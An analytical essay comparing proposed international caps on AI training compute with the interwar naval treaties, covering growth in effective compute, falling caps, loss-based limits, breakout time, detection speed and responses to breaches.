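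Experiments at a fixed scale show roughly how much progress could continue under a cap. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the publicly known methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025 in training runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. Over those six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain for small runs at less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. At these rates, effective compute under a fixed cap would grow 3.5- to 7-fold in three years, much less than the 27-fold or 1,000-fold in the table.

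These lower rates probably understate progress under a cap that began now. They leave out reinforcement learning, and they describe research by humans. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could test many improvements to data simply by trying them. They also warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models than for the small ones they trained.

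Progress also depends on the kind of cap. A limit on the size of each run would hinder researchers by stopping them from testing ideas at a larger scale, since many innovations that work in small models fail in large ones. But it would not limit the number of smaller tests. At 40 per cent utilisation, the example cluster of 100,000 chips could perform about 1,260 runs of 10^24 FLOP in a year, and a company that could no longer use it for one enormous run would have more chips free for experiments.

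### Changing the limit

The negotiators at Washington expected technology to change. Article XXI required the United States to arrange a conference as soon as possible after the treaty had been in force for eight years (August 1931) to consider whether technical and scientific developments called for amendments. The powers met in London the year before that conference was due. The clause guaranteed only a discussion, because the limits could change only if the governments agreed.

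Eight years is far too long to wait for the first review of an AI cap. If effective compute grew threefold a year under a fixed cap, it would grow 6,561-fold in that time. To keep it from doubling between reviews, the parties would have to meet every seven or eight months. At tenfold a year, they would have to meet every three or four months, which is hardly enough time to negotiate one change before the next is due.

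The parties could instead agree at the start that the cap would fall on a schedule. To hold effective compute steady, the cap after t years would have to be C / g^t. If the parties assumed threefold progress a year, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would fall to 3.7 × 10^24 after three years. The reductions would need no new agreement, and a party that wanted to stop them would have to ask openly. But the schedule's accuracy would depend on the guess about g. If methods improved tenfold a year, effective compute would still grow 37-fold in those three years. If they improved only twofold, it would shrink by 70 per cent, and the parties would be giving up more than they meant to.

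A cap would also become harder to verify as it fell. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s, running 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed, would need nearly four months to reach 10^26 FLOP but about four days to reach 3.7 × 10^24.

Lifland and colleagues propose that the US government test what models can do, partly with private tests that companies could not prepare for, and adjust its rules on compute based on the results rather than on a fixed schedule. This corrects for a wrong guess about g, but under an international agreement each party would have to let somebody test its best unreleased models.

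Pachocki proposes "common limits" based on loss and other measurements instead of compute. Developers would promise not to cross these limits until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI. A limit on loss would cover pretraining gains from both compute and methods. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a company could keep improving its models that way. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its loss per token look lower (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

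Loss is also easy to manipulate. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its measured loss would be infinite, because it would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter. They expect auditors to catch anything so crude, but subtler tricks might pass. They still favour a limit on loss, preferably with restrictions on research into better pretraining methods. Without such restrictions, companies would keep discovering improvements they could not yet use, which rivals could steal.

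Larsen and Dean propose a broader limit, on the share of compute that a company spends on capabilities research. It would cover experiments, generating training data and running models as researchers, as well as the final training run, so it would slow the growth of g as well as C. However, it depends on auditors inside the company.

Unlike a tonnage limit, a percentage cap allows more compute for research as a company's total compute grows. Suppose a company cuts capabilities research from 64 per cent of its compute to 15 per cent, while its total compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the recent rate for the world as a whole. After about 15 months, its capabilities research would use as much compute as before the cut. An absolute limit would avoid this problem, but the parties would have to agree on its size and know each company's total compute.

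Another proposal is to delay the use of new models in AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate a cap on research compute as about as good as a delay or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. The cap would slow progress immediately, while the delay would keep the newest models from helping to develop their successors. Neither policy removes the means to go faster. As Larsen and colleagues acknowledge, a company that abandoned a cap on research compute could move its chips back to capabilities research and make a sudden jump.

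## Warning time and the answer to a breach

A navy that abandoned the Washington treaty could not suddenly enlarge its battleship fleet, because battleships took years to build. The US Navy laid the keel of *North Carolina* on 27 October 1937 and commissioned the ship on 9 April 1941, almost three and a half years later, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *North Carolina III (BB-55)*. Japan began *Yamato* eight days after *North Carolina* and commissioned it on 16 December 1941, just over four years later, by the dates in Wikipedia's *Japanese battleship Yamato*.

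A rival that noticed a new battleship a year late could still start its own and finish about a year behind, a short delay for ships that normally served for twenty years. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, adds that warships were hard to hide and that nobody could convert them to or from other uses.

Warning helps a government only if it can act on it. British orders for naval guns and armour fell so low in the 1920s that one combine, Vickers-Armstrong, became the sole supplier, and the Admiralty kept its plant open with tiny orders. Britain and the United States also put off building ships that the treaties allowed. One argument for waiting was that ships built when danger appeared would be more modern. Hall objects that this overlooked how long ships take to build.

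### What the treaties allowed a party to do

Article XXI of the 1922 treaty (printed in Foreign Relations of the United States) let a power that felt less secure call a conference. But the conference could amend the treaty only by mutual agreement, so a power that had broken the limits could block any change.

Under Article XXII, if a power at war suspended its obligations, the others had to consult, and each could suspend its own if they failed to agree. Article XXIII let any power end the treaty for all five with two years' notice, and all five then had to meet within a year. A government that discovered an overweight cruiser could therefore only ask for a discussion or end the whole treaty.

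The London treaty of 1930 added what diplomats came to call an escalator clause. Article 21 of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* applied to the limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, which bound only the United States, Britain and Japan. If any other power's shipbuilding threatened one of the three, it could raise its own tonnage after telling the other two by how much and why. The other two could then increase theirs proportionately. The clause did not cover cheating by one of the three.

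Britain never used the clause, although the French and Italian fleets of smaller ships grew beyond the share Britain wanted to allow them. Hall says the British feared upsetting the balance with the United States and Japan. For example, if Britain had added 10,000 tons of heavy cruisers to meet a threat from Italy, increases in proportion to the 1930 limits would have allowed the Americans about 12,300 more tons and the Japanese about 7,400.

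The next treaty, signed in London in March 1936 by the United States, Britain and France, dropped the limits on total tonnage. It kept limits on the size and guns of each ship and relied heavily on advance notice, as NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* shows. Each party had to send the others its building programme in the first four months of every year. At least four months before laying a keel, it also had to send fifteen details of the ship, including its designed speed, horsepower, type of fuel and guns. An important change to the design restarted the four months. The notice period and building time together would have given a rival nearly four years' warning of a ship like *North Carolina*.

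The treaty also barred parties from starting major warships they had not announced, so an unannounced hull was a breach whatever the ship weighed. A compute cap could borrow this rule by requiring parties to declare every large training run before it starts. Anyone who detected an undeclared run could then show a breach without proving how many operations it used.

Three clauses of the 1936 treaty dealt with powers that stayed outside or with other changes:

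- Under Article 4, the limit on battleship guns would rise from 14 inches to 16 if any of the five Washington powers had not accepted the lower figure by 1 April 1937.
- Under Article 25, a party could exceed the limits on size and guns if a power outside the treaty authorised, built or bought an oversized ship. It had to notify the others and consult them for three months.
- Under Article 26, a party that felt threatened by some other change could depart from its announced building programme for that year, also after three months.

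The gun clause worked without anyone having to establish what Japan was building. Japan declined the 14-inch limit on 27 March 1937, according to Hansard (1937), the record of debates in the British Parliament. The limit rose to 16 inches, and *North Carolina*, begun seven months later, carried guns of that size.

### Japan leaves and the others raise the limit

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would end the Washington treaty, after all the other powers had refused its request to give notice jointly. In the note, Saito, its ambassador in Washington, said that Japan wanted to abolish the ratio system and to abolish or strictly limit "aggressive war vessels". He also denied any intention of "naval aggrandisement".

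The treaty bound Japan for two more years, which gave both Japan and its rivals time to prepare. Hall notes that Japan's 1934 building programme included many ships due for completion in 1937, just after the limits expired.

Japan then declined to join the 1936 treaty, which would have given it advance information about the other navies but required it to reveal its own plans. In December 1936 the American ambassador in Tokyo, Grew (1936), relayed press reports that the navy minister objected because the treaty did not make each signatory disclose its entire defence plan. By April 1938 Japanese naval circles were more candid, calling secrecy indispensable to a country with a weaker navy, according to a news agency report in Papers Past's *Navy Strength*.

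On 5 February 1938 Britain, France and the United States told Japan that they had heard persistent reports of oversized Japanese ships. The three governments said they would resume their "liberty of action" unless Japan gave explicit assurances that the reports were unfounded, according to Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden's statement to the House of Commons (Hansard, 1938). A week later Japan refused to give those assurances.

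A private approach also failed. Johnson, the American chargé d'affaires in London, reported that the Japanese ambassador there had asked on his own initiative what assurances would be enough. The Foreign Office wanted a statement that Japan was not building ships beyond the treaty limits and did not currently intend to. It also wanted Japan's maximum tonnages and gun sizes, and a warning before any change. Japan would have received similar information in return. But in July a British minister told Parliament that Japan had supplied nothing before or during the talks.

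None of the three governments could prove that Japan was building an oversized ship. The French said they could not establish it "with certainty". The American Secretary of State, Hull (1938), telegraphed on 8 March that there was "no completely convincing evidence", and that using Article 25 was therefore open to serious objection. Hull thought Japan's refusal to answer was itself a threat to American security. Article 26 seems to fit that argument better, but it released a party only from its building programme, not from the 35,000-ton limit.

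The three governments went ahead under Article 25 anyway, and on 30 June they signed a protocol that raised the battleship limit to 45,000 tons (Hansard, 1938). Britain had wanted a lower figure and said it would stay at 40,000 for the present. France had worried about how bigger ships would affect its position, and said in April that it would not use the clause unless another European power passed 35,000. The response to Japan therefore left France worse off, even though France had kept to the limit.

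The response came less than eight months after Japan laid *Yamato*'s keel and more than three years before the ship entered service. It was timely but too small, since *Yamato* displaced 64,000 tons. Because battleships took years to build, the other powers had time to respond before they knew the facts.

### Why governments seldom protested

Japan was no longer bound by any limit in 1938, so the three powers were not accusing it of a breach. Governments were even more reluctant to accuse a treaty partner. The naval history blog Navy General Board explains that an accusation needed solid evidence, which the democracies did not have, and had diplomatic consequences well beyond naval agreements. It describes the escalator clause as a way to hedge.

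Lack of evidence doesn't explain every failure to protest a breach. Britain apparently had good evidence that the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* was overweight, and still said nothing. A protest would have offered little benefit, because if Italy had refused to act, Britain's only remedy under the treaty would have been to give notice, which would have freed Italy to build whatever it liked.

Public demands could also backfire. Papers Past's *Details Refused* reports that Japanese naval circles called the joint note of February 1938 a diplomatic blunder and an affront that had hardened the attitude of more moderate officers. This claim suited them, but the Foreign Office also believed that publicity would ruin any chance of success in its private talks with the ambassador.

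A government that caught a rival slightly exceeding a compute cap would have the same reasons to keep quiet. The events of 1938 suggest a partial remedy. An agreement could list questions that each party must answer within a fixed time and allow a limited response if a party refuses. The other side would then need to prove only the refusal, so it could protect its sources. Parties might use the questions to fish for secrets, so the agreement would have to define them narrowly.

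### A run that takes 23 days

Breakout time is the time a party needs, once it decides to break a limit, to gain a significant advantage. If the party already has the chips, its breakout time may be little more than the length of one training run. Suppose it has 500,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, and achieves 40 per cent utilisation. Together they perform

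500,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 5 × 10^20 operations per second

and reach 10^27 FLOP in 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. The assumed speed is roughly that of an Nvidia B200 working in a 16-bit format, and a site with one gigawatt of computing power could hold about 500,000 of them. The table shows how long other numbers of the same chips would take.

| Chips | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
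|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 116 days |
| 500,000 | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | 23 days |

A developer would also need time to prepare the data before the main run, and to train the model further and test it afterward. But the developer could do much of the preparation legally, in small runs under the cap, before deciding to cheat.

Breakout is much slower for a party that must first obtain chips or build a site. Even the fastest large data centres take many months to build, and satellites can observe the construction. The 500,000 chips are equivalent to about 1.25 million H100s, or roughly 14 per cent of what the world's suppliers probably shipped in the third quarter of 2026. An order of that size would appear in a manufacturer's records, though a foreign government might not see those records. A party could shorten the delay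 by building up a hidden stock over several years, which the gaps in current chip counts would allow.

A strict limit on hardware would therefore restore something like the warning time of 1922. A party with only 10,000 of these chips would need 3.2 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, nearly as long as the United States took to build *North Carolina*. But even with this hardware limit, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would give almost no warning.

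### How fast detection must be

To stop a run before it passes the cap, the other party has to detect it, confirm what it is, decide on a response and make the response effective. If the run uses 500,000 chips and the cap is 10^26 operations, the other party has 2.3 days to do all this. If it stops a planned run of 10^27 operations on the tenth day, the developer has already used 4.3 × 10^26 and has saved copies of a partly trained model, from which it could later resume training.

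A data centre's power meter might be fast enough to give warning, but its readings could not show how long a run would last. Satellite images and customs records are far too slow.

Governments are also slow to respond. In 1938 the three naval powers took 145 days to get from their joint note to the new limit. In that time the example cluster could complete six consecutive runs of 10^27 FLOP. During the three months of consultation under Article 25, it could complete three runs and most of a fourth. The parties to a compute cap would therefore have to agree on their responses in advance, as the negotiators of 1936 did with the gun clause.

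A navy's natural response to a breach was to build a similar ship. A rival with an equal cluster could train a similar model in 23 days, so the cheat's lead would be about as long as the delay in detection. If the rival noticed on day 30, it would finish on day 53, a month behind. Competitors already seem to live with leads of this length, since Amodei has remarked that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A month would matter far more if the new model could greatly speed up research on its successors or break into the rival's computers.

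Matching the breach would also leave two models above the cap. If the cap is meant to keep anyone from training a dangerously capable model, a second one increases the danger.

Inspectors cannot reliably eliminate a finished model, because a developer could delete it in front of them and keep a copy. They might still restrict its use, because running many copies of a large model takes many chips, but they would have to keep checking those chips for as long as the model remained dangerous.

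A formal right to leave would raise a different problem if the cap limited only training, because a party could keep buying chips throughout the notice period. The Washington treaty required two years' notice, which was less time than it took to build a battleship. If a party's chip stock grew 3.3-fold a year, the recent world rate, after two years it would have nearly eleven times as many H100-equivalents as when it gave notice. The agreement could prevent this by freezing purchases once a party gave notice, if the others could verify the freeze.

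### Whether restraint cost those who kept it

The R Street Institute, an American think tank, cites the Washington treaty as a warning. Its *AI Dialogue with China*, written shortly before a 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, supports talks but opposes any binding limit. In its account, the treaty favoured the party willing to leave, because Japan withdrew in 1934 and began unrestricted construction after the other parties had organised their navies around its limits.

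The dates weaken this argument. Japan gave notice in 1934, but the limits lasted until the end of 1936, and Japan laid down *Yamato* ten months later. The United States had begun a new battleship the week before. The other treaty powers could also escape their remaining limits, and did so in 1938. But R Street is right that habits and designs outlast legal limits. Britain had started its *King George V* battleships before Japan rejected the 14-inch gun limit, and the ships kept 14-inch guns when the limit rose to 16 inches.

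*Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) makes a better case that restraint was harmful. Congress hesitated to pay even for ships the treaties allowed, because a later agreement might require the navy to scrap them. Costlow quotes the historian John Mauer, who argues that slow American and British rearmament gave Japan a reason to strike in 1941, before the two countries caught up. A Japanese government paper of September 1941 supports Mauer, warning that American naval strength would overtake Japan's after the following autumn.

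But a limit does not directly hold back a navy that stays below it. For much of the period the United States and Britain had fewer cruisers, destroyers and submarines than the 1930 treaty permitted, while Japan built up to its limits. Hall attributes the American and British shortfall to tight budgets, the belief that no war was near, and hopes of further arms cuts. Costlow's own first lesson is that arms control mostly ratifies what governments have already decided. If so, the treaties are only partly to blame for the ships the two navies lacked, because Congress and Parliament did not want to buy them.

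Hone (1979), in *The Effectiveness of the "Washington Treaty" Navy*, uses the Second World War to test whether the treaty achieved its two aims. It was meant to leave each signatory just strong enough to defend itself, and to make an attempt at outright victory too great a gamble for anyone to risk war. The second aim failed when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The first fared better, since the three American carriers at Midway six months later, all built to treaty limits, sank four Japanese carriers. One battle cannot show how a larger pre-war navy would have done, or whether it would have deterred the attack on Pearl Harbor.

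Restraint can even help a country if it spends the savings on something more useful. Hall thinks Britain's 1935 naval agreement with Germany may have had this effect by accident. Without a known limit on the German fleet, Britain might have spent some of the money it put into aircraft before 1940 on battleships instead.

R Street's other example, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, is closer to the danger under a compute cap. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built a huge weapons programme, whereas Japan left the naval treaty openly and with years of warning. R Street is right that an illegal research programme can look like a legal one, but it overstates the difference when it says AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because computing hardware is a rough equivalent.

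How far a compute cap would set back a party that obeyed it depends on what that party gave up. If it stopped large training runs but kept its chips and engineers, it could resume within days of discovering a breach, though its rival could break the cap just as fast. If both sides also gave up most of their chips, each would have far more warning of a breach, but the party that had obeyed would need months or years to recover, much as Britain needed time to revive the industry that made its guns and armour.
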